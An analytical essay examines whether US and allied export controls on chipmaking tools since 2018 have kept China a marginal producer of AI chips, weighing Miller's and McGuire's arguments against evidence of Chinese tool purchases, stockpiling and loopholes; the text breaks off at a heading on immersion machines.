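# Whether export controls have kept China a marginal producer of AI chips since 2018

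## How AI chips are made and which tools China has been refused

Since 2018 the United States and its allies have tried to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The historian Chris Miller concluded in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that as a result China "remains a marginal producer of AI chips". It can be disputed both that China's output is marginal and that the lack of these machines keeps it so.

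### From a silicon wafer to an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models. Data centres buy it as a package containing several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the computing, and some designs put two or more logic dies in one package. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the logic dies, close enough to supply them with data quickly. Packaging joins these parts on a common base. Chips are counted as finished packages, so a company that makes two million logic dies may end up with only one million chips.

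Every die starts as part of a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. The wafer goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A deposition machine lays a thin film over the wafer. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, a developer washes away the parts of the coating that the light has altered, and an etching machine cuts into the film wherever the coating is gone. Inspection machines check for faults, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. According to IAPS, a chip factory, or fab, costs $10 billion to $20 billion, and these machines account for 70 to 80% of that.

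Engineers classify fabs by process node, the generation of manufacturing technology they use. Nodes have names such as 14 nm or 7 nm (nanometres). A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, though it no longer measures any particular feature of the chip. The other important figure is yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Yield tends to be lower for AI chips because their logic dies are so large. A standard lithography machine can expose a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, and AI chip designers often use much of it. A speck of dust that ruins one die of that size wastes a much larger share of the wafer than one that ruins a phone processor on a wafer of several hundred.

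Most companies in the industry do only one part of this work. Nvidia, in the United States, designs the AI chips that most of the world's data centres use. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, designs a rival series called Ascend through its subsidiary HiSilicon. Cambricon is a smaller Chinese designer that specialises in AI chips. Designers usually rely on a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. China's most advanced is SMIC, a partly state-owned company based in Shanghai, which makes processors for Huawei. CXMT is the Chinese memory maker with the best prospects of producing HBM. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that are central to the dispute.

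### Printing small features with and without EUV

Two kinds of ASML machine matter here, and the difference between them comes down to the wavelength of the light. The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows a simple formula:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

The half-pitch is the width of one line in a tightly packed row of lines and gaps. λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ stands for everything else engineers can do to sharpen the image. In a single exposure, k₁ cannot physically fall below 0.25.

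Immersion DUV machines, the older kind, use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With k₁ at 0.27, close to its lower limit, the formula gives lines of about 38 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines have a much lower numerical aperture, 0.33, but their light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm, so they print lines of about 13 nm with a less demanding k₁ of 0.32.

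Producing 13.5 nm light is the hard part of EUV lithography. Inside the machine, a laser hits droplets of tin and turns them into a plasma that emits EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it travels through a vacuum and is directed by mirrors instead of the lenses used in older machines. It reflects about eleven times between source and wafer, and only about 2% of it reaches the wafer. According to IAPS, ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion to turn the technology into a product. No other company sells EUV machines. China's own EUV machine was still a prototype in December 2025, and its builders did not expect it to produce working chips before 2028.

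A fab without EUV can still make lines finer than 38 nm through multi-patterning, which prints one layer in several exposures, with the lines of each pass falling into the gaps left by the last. The extra exposures take more machine time and create more chances to spoil the wafer. A Chinese patent from late 2023, held by a company that works with Huawei, describes a fourfold version for reaching features found at the 5 nm node.

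China can make 7 nm chips without EUV machines. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that TSMC itself was mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022 at the latest. The first ones were for mining cryptocurrency, which needs simpler chips than a phone does. According to the paper, EUV makes production more reliable, faster and larger in scale, which lowers its cost. China has been able to make AI chips for years, so the claim to test is about how many it makes.

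### The machine that never shipped

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018. The date comes from the Nikkei Asian Review, as cited in Silicon UK's *US ‘Pressured’ Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*; ASML did not name the customer. The Dutch government gave ASML an export licence for the sale. In January 2020, Reuters reported, relying largely on unnamed officials, that the Trump administration had pressed the Dutch hard to cancel it (*Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*).

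American officials first looked for a way to stop the sale on their own authority. Regulations at the time let Washington require a licence for many high-technology goods from other countries only if American components made up more than 25% of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine, and one of Reuters' sources said it fell short of that threshold. American officials then tried to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale. The two sides held at least four rounds of talks, including meetings at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale during a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology.

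By then the licence had already expired, unused, on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch government granted no new one in the eight weeks that a renewal would normally take. A public Dutch database records both facts, so they don't depend on anonymous sources. The $150 million machine was not delivered. Early in 2020, CSIS reports, the Trump administration and the Dutch government informally agreed to withhold EUV from China, with the Dutch defence ministry strongly in favour. The Netherlands only had to refuse a licence and needed no new law, because EUV machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a pact among some forty states on goods with both civilian and military uses.

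Under American pressure, the Dutch government refused to let ASML sell its EUV lithography machine to China. American officials had looked for a rule of their own that would cover the machine and had not found one. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) wrongly attributes the block to American rules imposed in 2019.

Industry sources told CSIS that ASML was about to ship SMIC an EUV machine and that SMIC planned to develop its EUV process with European laboratories such as IMEC in Belgium. ASML has still not delivered an EUV machine to any Chinese chipmaker.

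### From one company to a whole country

For the next three years, EUV was almost the only machine that China definitely could not buy. In September 2020 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for some sales to SMIC, citing the risk of military use. In December 2020 it put SMIC on the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. Licence applications for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV, faced a "presumption of denial". Officials would judge all other applications case by case.

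The word "uniquely" made most of the rule ineffective. Nearly every machine that can make 10 nm chips can also make 14 nm chips, and industry sources told CSIS that a fab moving between those nodes sometimes reuses more than 90% of its equipment. Suppliers truthfully said so in their licence applications, and the department often approved them. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it issued 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for sales to SMIC. Some machines needed no licence because American firms had built them in Singapore or Malaysia, and the rule covered only goods of American origin. According to industry sources, approvals for SMIC's most advanced sites seem to have stopped after August 2021. Almost the only thing the listing definitely blocked was EUV, which the Dutch were already withholding.

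The rules that the Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole, whichever company was buying. A supplier needed a licence to send equipment to any fab in China that made chips beyond set thresholds. The threshold for logic chips was 14 or 16 nm and below, where transistors take on a three-dimensional shape. For memory, it was 18 nm for DRAM, the kind used in HBM, and 128 layers for flash. Licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs faced a presumption of denial, while those for foreign-owned fabs were reviewed case by case. The rules also covered spare parts, software updates and maintenance, and they barred American citizens and residents from helping the covered fabs without a licence.

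In CSIS's reading, the Biden administration wanted not just to freeze Chinese chip manufacturing but to push it back to a level before 14 nm by cutting off support for existing production lines. The threat was credible. Industry experts told the think tank that all of China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced machine that a 7 nm fab needs. YMTC, which makes flash memory, did retreat, shelving a 232-layer product, perhaps only temporarily. SMIC, however, advanced. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor that was harder to make than the earlier mining chips. The processor is not a fair test of the October 2022 rules alone, since SMIC had been working on the process from early 2020 at the latest and did much of the development before the rules.

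### The allies' rules and the tightening of 2024

American rules alone could not keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, because Japan and the Netherlands also make them. Both governments agreed to impose their own controls. KubeDojo's *The Chip War*, a secondary source, says the Japanese controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September 2023, while Fortune dates the start of the Dutch controls to January 2024. The dates probably differ because licences let ASML keep shipping some machines until the end of 2023. Either way, for about a year after October 2022, a Chinese fab that could not buy an American machine could often still buy a Japanese or Dutch one.

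The Dutch rules also did not cover machines that China had already installed. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, and Fortune reported that by April 2024 American officials were pressing the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing equipment they had sold to Chinese customers before the controls began.

The United States took its next large step at the end of the Biden administration. On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, put into effect *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which the Federal Register published on 5 December. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's summary, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), the rule placed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking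 equipment and three types of software, and also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A companion rule added 140 entities to the Entity List.

The December 2024 package addressed two weaknesses in the earlier rules. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes that it covered DUV multi-patterning techniques and "node-agnostic" tools, meaning machines that serve both old and new nodes, which addresses the problem with "uniquely required". The package also extended the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, to chipmaking machines. Washington had no such power over ASML in 2018. IAPS gives the example of a Japanese manufacturer that used American machines, software or chips to build a tool and may therefore need an American licence to send it to China.

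Some important buyers were not on the Entity List. The Congressional Research Service found that CXMT, for example, was not listed as of September 2025 and could still buy American chipmaking equipment, although it could not get EUV or certain other advanced tools.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has tightened tool controls in some places and held back in others. In September 2025 the Commerce Department listed another 23 Chinese entities, including firms it accused of passing controlled equipment to SMIC. That month it also withdrew, with effect from 31 December, a standing permission that let the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix bring tools into their Chinese plants without individual licences.

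The department published the most ambitious measure of 2025, the Affiliates Rule, on 30 September. It extends the restrictions on a listed company to the firms it owns by half or more. This could matter a good deal for tool controls because, according to IAPS, Huawei has used large networks of affiliated companies to get round limits on named buyers. The department suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, after about six weeks. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

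The only clear tightening of tool controls in 2026 came in April, when the Commerce Department sent letters ordering several equipment companies to halt certain shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. American officials believed the plants might be making the country's most sophisticated chips. The journalist Karen Freifeld, who broke the story on 28 April, named Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, the leading American toolmakers, as likely recipients. *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, adds that the letters also covered Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking subsidiary. Such letters bind their recipients immediately, and the department need not publish a rule.

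A larger regulation took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists its changes. They include changes on Chinese firms' use of AI chips in data centres abroad and stricter checks by foundries on their customers, but none on chipmaking tools.

Tool controls remain loosest on immersion DUV machines. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) found in June that SMIC and Huawei were still acquiring them. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict both the machines and their servicing, but EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 27 November. The Dutch government had called the bill's reach unacceptable, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports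 unacceptable* (2026).

### Four kinds of control

Besides trying to keep chipmaking tools from China, the United States has imposed three other restrictions. People debating the controls often credit one restriction with the effects of another. The start dates below follow Reuters, CSIS and the Congressional Research Service.

| Control | What it denies China | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Tool controls | Chipmaking machines, their parts and servicing | June 2019 for EUV, when the Dutch licence lapsed; October 2022 for a broad range of machines |
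| Foundry controls | Manufacture of Chinese designs in foreign fabs, above all TSMC's | May 2020, for chips that Huawei designs |
| Chip controls | Finished AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 | October 2022 |
| Memory controls | HBM | December 2024 |

Miller's claim concerns only the first row. He attributes the low number of AI chips coming out of Chinese fabs to "restricted access to chipmaking tools". The chip controls limit how many Nvidia processors China can buy, and those processors don't count as Chinese output. If anything, blocking imports gives Chinese customers a reason to order from Huawei.

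Foundry controls are easy to confuse with tool controls because both limit how many chips Huawei can sell. But a logic die that TSMC makes for Huawei is a Taiwanese product, so losing access to TSMC shrinks Huawei's supply without changing how many wafers SMIC can process. Miller reports in AI Frontiers that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC before the traffic ended in 2024. Any count of "Huawei chips" from those years must therefore separate TSMC's dies from SMIC's before it can be used to judge the effect of tool controls.

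The effects of the tool controls are harder to isolate for memory. If Huawei has logic dies from SMIC but no HBM to pair with them, it finishes fewer chips, regardless of the machines in SMIC's fabs. But Huawei depends on foreign HBM partly because CXMT cannot buy the best tools either, as AI Frontiers notes. A memory shortage can therefore result partly from the memory controls and partly from the delayed effect of the tool controls, and separating the two requires evidence about CXMT as well as SMIC.

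The dates also limit what Miller's claim can explain. The American campaign began in 2018, and for more than three years after the EUV licence lapsed, a Chinese fab with money could buy nearly every other tool on the market, except for SMIC's most advanced sites from August 2021. Even after that, the Congressional Research Service observes, the slow drafting of American rules may have warned Chinese firms and given them time to stockpile. Only EUV machines have been missing from the start, and a shortage of etching or deposition machines could hardly have begun before late 2022.

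## The case that tool controls have kept China marginal

Miller's article briefly argues that tool controls have held China back. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, has defended this view in more detail. He worked on technology controls at the National Security Council for almost three years under President Biden, so he is partly defending his own work. Their view of EUV, at least, is widely shared. David Feith, another former National Security Council official, told the Senate that EUV is the clearest case of a control that worked (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). Even AEI, whose *Lithography Loophole* criticizes the 2022 rules for leaving China its immersion DUV machines, accepts that the United States and its allies succeeded in denying China EUV.

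### Miller's argument in steps

In the order of its logic, Miller's argument in AI Frontiers runs as follows:

1. SMIC was about to get EUV. It would have received its first machine in 2019 and would probably have bought many more.
2. The Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure, and controls on other tools followed.
3. China makes few AI chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 in 2025.
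4. China buys far more than that abroad. In 2024 it reportedly imported, legally, about a million chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market.
5. Even Huawei depends on foreign fabs. Its largest source of chips was TSMC, which supplied more than 2 million through a shell company.
6. Restricted access to tools has therefore "severely hindered" China's chip industry and left it a marginal producer.

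The last step relies on Miller's expectation that SMIC would rank second only to TSMC if China had the tools. His claim is narrower than a general defence of export controls. He thinks the controls have not seriously slowed Chinese AI models, and he says the most important uncertainty is how fast China can expand its own chip production.

Step 2 is an observation, and the best documented of the six steps. Step 1 is only partly an observation. SMIC had placed an order and ASML had an export licence, so it is a safe guess that ASML would have delivered a machine in 2019, but the claim that "many more" would have followed is a counterfactual prediction.

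Steps 3 to 5 are also observations, but their quality is uneven. Lutnick's figure was a forecast made around the middle of the year, not a count. It also covers only one year, so it cannot show whether output was flat or rising. The import figure shows that Chinese companies wanted many chips that domestic suppliers were not providing, but not that those suppliers were unable to make them, since some buyers would have preferred Nvidia anyway. Miller himself attributes Nvidia's position partly to the quality of its chips and the depth of its software.

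The comparison with TSMC mixes units. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimates that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million logic dies for Huawei, while the 200,000 figure for Huawei counts finished chips. Huawei's leading chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two logic dies, so the comparison makes TSMC's production look up to twice as large as it should. If some of Huawei's 200,000 chips contained TSMC dies, Chinese fabs made even less than step 3 suggests, which would support Miller's claim that China is marginal.

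The causal claims are in step 6 and in Miller's remark on step 5 that China's inability to make advanced chips in volume explains why Huawei and others turned to smuggling. That is plausible, but Huawei would have had a reason to take TSMC's dies even if SMIC had spare capacity, because TSMC's process is better.

### What has changed since July 2025

Steps 1 and 2 still hold, since no Chinese chipmaker has received an EUV machine. On step 3, the research group Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, four times Lutnick's forecast, and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The trade in step 4 has also changed. American officials approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that they are listed in the records as "Approved,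 not shipped". On step 5, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stock of foreign dies in 2026 and expects the new Ascend 950 to rely much more on SMIC.

China is harder to call marginal, at least by count, if it makes 1.5 million chips a year rather than 200,000. But as the TSMC dies run out, Huawei's output becomes a better measure of what Chinese fabs can do, and so a better test of the tool controls.

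### McGuire's argument from quality and volume

Miller argues mainly from the number of chips, but McGuire's argument holds even if that number is several times higher. He says that tool controls keep SMIC at 7 nm, so Huawei's chips can improve only slowly, and that Huawei cannot make enough of them to compensate.

In *Protecting the Foundation*, his November testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) called the tool controls "the single biggest constraint" on China's progress in chipmaking. His main evidence is that China has fallen further behind the leading manufacturers. In 2019 it was two generations behind Intel, Samsung and TSMC in making logic chips. By late 2025 it was three behind, or five counting only the nodes where it is not short of capacity. It still could not make logic chips more advanced than 7 nm at scale.

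A company stuck at one node loses the easiest way to improve a chip, which is to move to a more advanced node. Nvidia last used a 7 nm process for the A100, released in 2020. According to McGuire, Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C are already among the most powerful chips ever made at that node, so Huawei has little room left to improve. In December 2025 he estimated that Nvidia's best chip had about five times the processing power of Huawei's best. Based on the companies' published plans, that ratio would reach seventeen by the second half of 2027.

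"7 nm" is a loose label here, because SMIC has improved its process since its first 7 nm chips and Epoch AI places the current and next versions in a "5–7 nm" class. SMIC still trails TSMC in transistor density. Its densest process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next version to be only 20% denser.

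The lower yield of large dies makes matters worse. McGuire contrasted AI chips with phone processors on this point in a 2026 conversation with Mallaby, a journalist and Council on Foreign Relations fellow, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said in an earlier interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, that Huawei produces more than 50 million phone chips a year. SMIC can evidently run a 7 nm process in volume, but this gives little indication of how many large dies it can produce. The phone chips also use wafers that could have been used for AI chips.

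Huawei plans to release two versions of the Ascend 950 in 2026, both with less processing power than the older 910C. This supports this part of the argument better than any production estimate does. McGuire suggested that SMIC might be struggling to make powerful chips, and that TSMC might have made most or all of the earlier ones. Epoch AI has since found that Huawei shrank each of the chip's two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. It says the likely reason is that smaller dies give a better yield, which matters more as production moves from TSMC to SMIC. If Huawei accepted a weaker flagship to get smaller dies, it probably has a real yield problem.

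Huawei's answer to weaker chips is to make more of them and connect them in large systems. McGuire has no quarrel with the engineering. When he worked on the question in government, he told ChinaTalk, analysts assumed that Huawei could link its chips together without losing any performance. He doubts that it can make enough of them, and he offered a rough calculation for 2027:

- Nvidia makes 7 to 8 million chips, each 26 times as powerful as Huawei's.
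- To match that computing power, Huawei needs about 200 million chips.
- McGuire assumes that 30% of dies work, that 75% of packages survive assembly and that half of the 7 nm capacity goes to AI chips. On those terms he puts the requirement at 11 million wafers.
- TSMC's entire production, across all its nodes, is about 17 million wafers a year.

The inputs are uncertain. By December McGuire had lowered the ratio from 26 to 17 and raised Nvidia's output to about 10 million chips, which means Huawei would still need about 170 million chips to match it. No plausible correction would bring that number within SMIC's capacity. His December article also considered a scenario in which Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, double his median assumption, and Huawei still produced only about 2% of Nvidia's computing power.

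This is convincing evidence that Huawei will not match Nvidia soon, but weaker evidence about the effect of the tool controls, because the gap also widens when Nvidia speeds up. Huawei could double its production every year and still fall behind by this measure. Nvidia's gains come partly from better design and larger packages as well as denser transistors, and export rules caused none of these.

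McGuire expected Huawei to have nothing better than Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960 arrived in the fourth quarter of 2027, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported in September that the training version would come three quarters earlier. When Huawei announced the change, it also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. If Huawei meets the new date, McGuire will have been too pessimistic about the quality of its chips but right about the shortage.

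McGuire testified that the current controls are working but "not well enough", mainly because Dutch and Japanese companies still sell and service tools that American firms are not allowed to.

### From low output to its cause

China makes few AI chips compared with the leading producers, and other countries have denied it important tools. Neither Miller nor McGuire can conclude from these two facts alone that the denial caused the low output.

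China was behind before the controls could have had much effect. In McGuire's comparison, SMIC is three generations behind the leaders, but it was already two behind in 2019. The controls can explain the third generation and any catching up they prevented. The amount they prevented may be large, but it can only be estimated.

Gregory Allen of CSIS warned the Senate in December 2025 against being too quick to credit export controls for China's struggles with chipmaking tools. China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without facing any American controls on that equipment, while it has struggled with chipmaking tools under heavy controls. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen thinks the difference is mainly because chipmaking tools are far more complex. He still considers tool controls the most important that the United States has imposed.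 He told the senators it was "possible" that Chinese chipmakers would be at or near parity with the global leaders if they had been able to buy EUV and other advanced machines. Miller is more confident of this than Allen.

Other restrictions could also explain the low output, and McGuire himself gave evidence for two of them in his ChinaTalk interview. He called HBM Huawei's "number one constraint now", which points to the memory controls. He also said that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip and had TSMC make it. Huawei then made no AI chips until 2024, he said, because it had lost access to TSMC, which was an effect of the foundry controls. In September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of the year to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production. If that forecast was right, extra tools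 for SMIC would have added few finished chips in the months that followed.

Defenders of the tool controls can reasonably reply that the other restrictions depend on them. Losing TSMC hurt Huawei so badly because no Chinese fab could take over the work, and losing foreign HBM hurts because CXMT cannot yet replace it. McGuire testified that the United States can withhold advanced chips from China only as long as China cannot make them itself. But the reply assumes that SMIC and CXMT would have filled the gap if they had been able to buy the machines, which is the point in dispute.

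Settling the matter would require year-by-year figures for how many Ascend dies came from SMIC and how many from TSMC. It would also require knowing whether Huawei was short of logic dies or of memory. If logic dies were piling up for lack of memory, SMIC did not cause that year's shortage of finished chips. The last requirement is a credible estimate of what SMIC would have achieved with the restricted tools, including the time it would have taken to learn to use EUV, since buying a machine does not by itself produce good yields.

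The hardest part of the case to prove is that tool controls explain why SMIC makes so few AI chips at 7 nm. A fab can make 7 nm chips without EUV, so the lack of EUV explains much better why SMIC has not moved far beyond 7 nm. To link the controls to low output, Miller and McGuire need evidence from inside the fabs that SMIC could not start enough wafers because it lacked particular machines, or that it lost an unusually large share of its dies because it had to use inferior machines.

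## The case that China got enough tools anyway

Some of the analysts who follow Chinese fabs most closely doubt that SMIC has been short of machines, apart from EUV. In their view, the refusal to ship EUV worked, but the other tool controls had so many gaps that Chinese chipmakers could still buy enough equipment for large output at 7 nm. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), published by SemiAnalysis in October of that year, made an early version of the argument and mapped the factories that Huawei was building through a network of smaller companies. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute made the argument again in *The Lithography Loophole*. All of these analysts want tighter controls, which gives them a reason to emphasize the gaps, but they all think the existing controls achieved something.

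### What China bought

The best purchase figures come from five toolmakers that together hold 80 to 85% of the world market: ASML, the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. They gave sales data to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which published the results in *Selling the Forges of the Future* in October 2025. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, which was 39% of the companies' revenue and 66% more than in 2022. This increase came over the same two years in which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands brought in their country-wide rules.

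That total includes machines for every sort of chip, and China was also building fabs for older ones. ASML's sales of immersion DUV machines are a better guide to advanced production, since SMIC uses these machines for its 7 nm chips. The committee's data give China's share of the machines ASML sold, counted in units:

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
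| Dry lithography (older, without the film of water) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

ASML shipped 129 immersion machines of the relevant type in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that China bought about 90 of them, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. China accounted for only 36% of ASML's revenue that year because other countries were buying the much more expensive EUV machines.

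The 90 machines are the most impressive number on this side of the debate, but nobody has shown how many went to fabs that can make AI chips. Memory makers and fabs making 28 nm chips also use immersion lithography. The Dutch technology news site IO+ reports in *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 machines could support several million 7 nm wafers, but they assume that all of the country's purchases served advanced logic.

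China kept buying chipmaking tools at a high rate through 2025. ASML's chief executive had expected China to provide "a bit over 25%" of the company's machine sales that year, but China provided 33% of its total revenue of €32.7 billion, or about €10.8 billion. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the share was 42% in the third quarter, up from 27% in the second. ASML then forecast a significant decline in sales to China for 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025).

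This time China's share of ASML's sales did fall, to about 20% by early December 2026. Chinese customers' spending fell by less, because demand from the AI boom elsewhere pushed up ASML's total sales. Those sales were €8.8 billion in the first quarter and €9.3 billion in the second (ASML, 2026), then €11.7 billion in the third (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). If the 20% share held throughout, Chinese customers spent roughly €6 billion in those nine months, against about €8 billion in an average nine months of 2025. The decline could mean that tighter rules had begun to reduce sales or that Chinese fabs had already stocked up. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, described it in advance as a return to "more reasonable business" after an unusually strong cycle.

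Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and probably have over 300 of them running, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

### Huawei's network of fabs

Patel and colleagues estimated that fabs controlled by Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would have made Huawei's network the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking tools. Together with SMIC and CXMT, which both work closely with Huawei, it would have ranked second, behind TSMC. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

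Most of these fabs do not carry Huawei's name. The best known are the advanced logic chipmaker Pengxinwei (PXW), the memory maker SwaySure, and Pengxinxu (PST). A Shenzhen city government investment company owns all three, along with SiCarrier, a toolmaker close to Huawei. Another fab, SiEn, is in Qingdao. The House Select Committee on the CCP says Huawei directs ostensibly independent companies like these, and that some of them make chips designed by a Huawei subsidiary.

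The spending estimates are rough. SemiAnalysis's estimate of $7.3 billion in 2024, a rise of 27%, implies that the network spent about $5.7 billion in 2023 and $13 billion over the two years. Yet in September 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had bought "over $9B" of tools, without giving a period. Both figures indicate a very large programme, but neither is precise enough to calculate how many chips the fabs could make.

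The network had also produced little by then. SemiAnalysis said in the same update that Huawei still outsourced all its high-volume production in China to SMIC. It mentioned reports that the new fabs could together overtake SMIC in 2026, so the purchases mainly indicate what Huawei might be able to make later.

### Buying before the allies' rules arrive

Japan and the Netherlands were slow to follow the American rules of October 2022. SemiAnalysis found that matching rules often come six months later or never. Meanwhile, Chinese fabs place rush orders for several years' worth of equipment, and Japanese suppliers charge them extra for quick delivery. Japan and the Netherlands also have no matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted machine can reach China through a third country.

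Dutch controls on lithography machines came long after the American rules of October 2022. The Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced immersion models in late 2023 and widened its controls in September 2024, almost two years after the American rules. Chinese buyers adapted to each step. Between 2023 and 2024, their orders for two of the newly restricted models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled.

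The expectation of a rule can be enough to make a company stockpile tools. According to SemiAnalysis, CXMT expected to be added to the Entity List in December 2024 and bought years' worth of tools beforehand. Washington then left it off the list, so CXMT could keep adding to its stockpile.

American companies also found a gap in the controls. Lam could not ship one of its etching chambers, essential for the newest 2 nm transistors, to China from its American factories. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Lam could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia, even to an advanced Chinese fab, as long as no Americans helped make, sell, install or service it. In December 2024, Washington closed much of this gap by extending the foreign direct product rule to machines made abroad. But it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, the two whose machines matter most.

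### Listing companies one at a time

Only a few types of machine are off limits to the whole of China. For most other types, whether a sale is legal depends on the buyer, and a company that is not on a restricted list can buy machines that a listed company cannot.

Patel and his colleagues found restricted and unrestricted sites next to each other in satellite photographs. Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up not on the Entity List, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, which has been on the list since December 2022. At SMIC, an enclosed "wafer bridge" with an automated track joins two buildings, one under restrictions and the other free to import tools for older processes. Wafers can cross the bridge, so a machine in the unrestricted building could perform a step in making a 7 nm chip without being moved. The photographs prove only that such sharing would be easy. The House committee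 did not look for illegal conduct, and wrote only that Chinese firms "could be" diverting tools.

The committee's sales data are firmer evidence. SwaySure, PST and SiEn were each among the thirty largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers from 2022 to 2024, but the United States did not list them until December 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already under American restrictions fell by $900 million. But its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025, including those not yet listed when they bought, rose by $2 billion. The committee infers that Lam may have replaced restricted customers with others doing the same work.

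Listing a Chinese company appears to reduce what it buys from the United States, but Dutch and Japanese firms go on supplying it. The three American toolmakers cut their sales to restricted Chinese companies by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million, while ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled theirs, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. The committee's definition of a restricted company is broad and includes companies on lists that do not require an export licence, but the contrast is still large.

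Washington also approved many sales to SMIC itself. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply it between January 2021 and December 2024 and received 110 approvals and 22 refusals; the rest were pending or were returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approvals were very unlikely to be for advanced tools. Sometimes the definitions in the rules also changed. CXMT's 18 nm memory process fell under the October 2022 rules until 2023, when the Commerce Department changed how it measured DRAM. That put the unchanged process just outside the limit, and CXMT renamed it 19 nm.

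### Legal immersion machines

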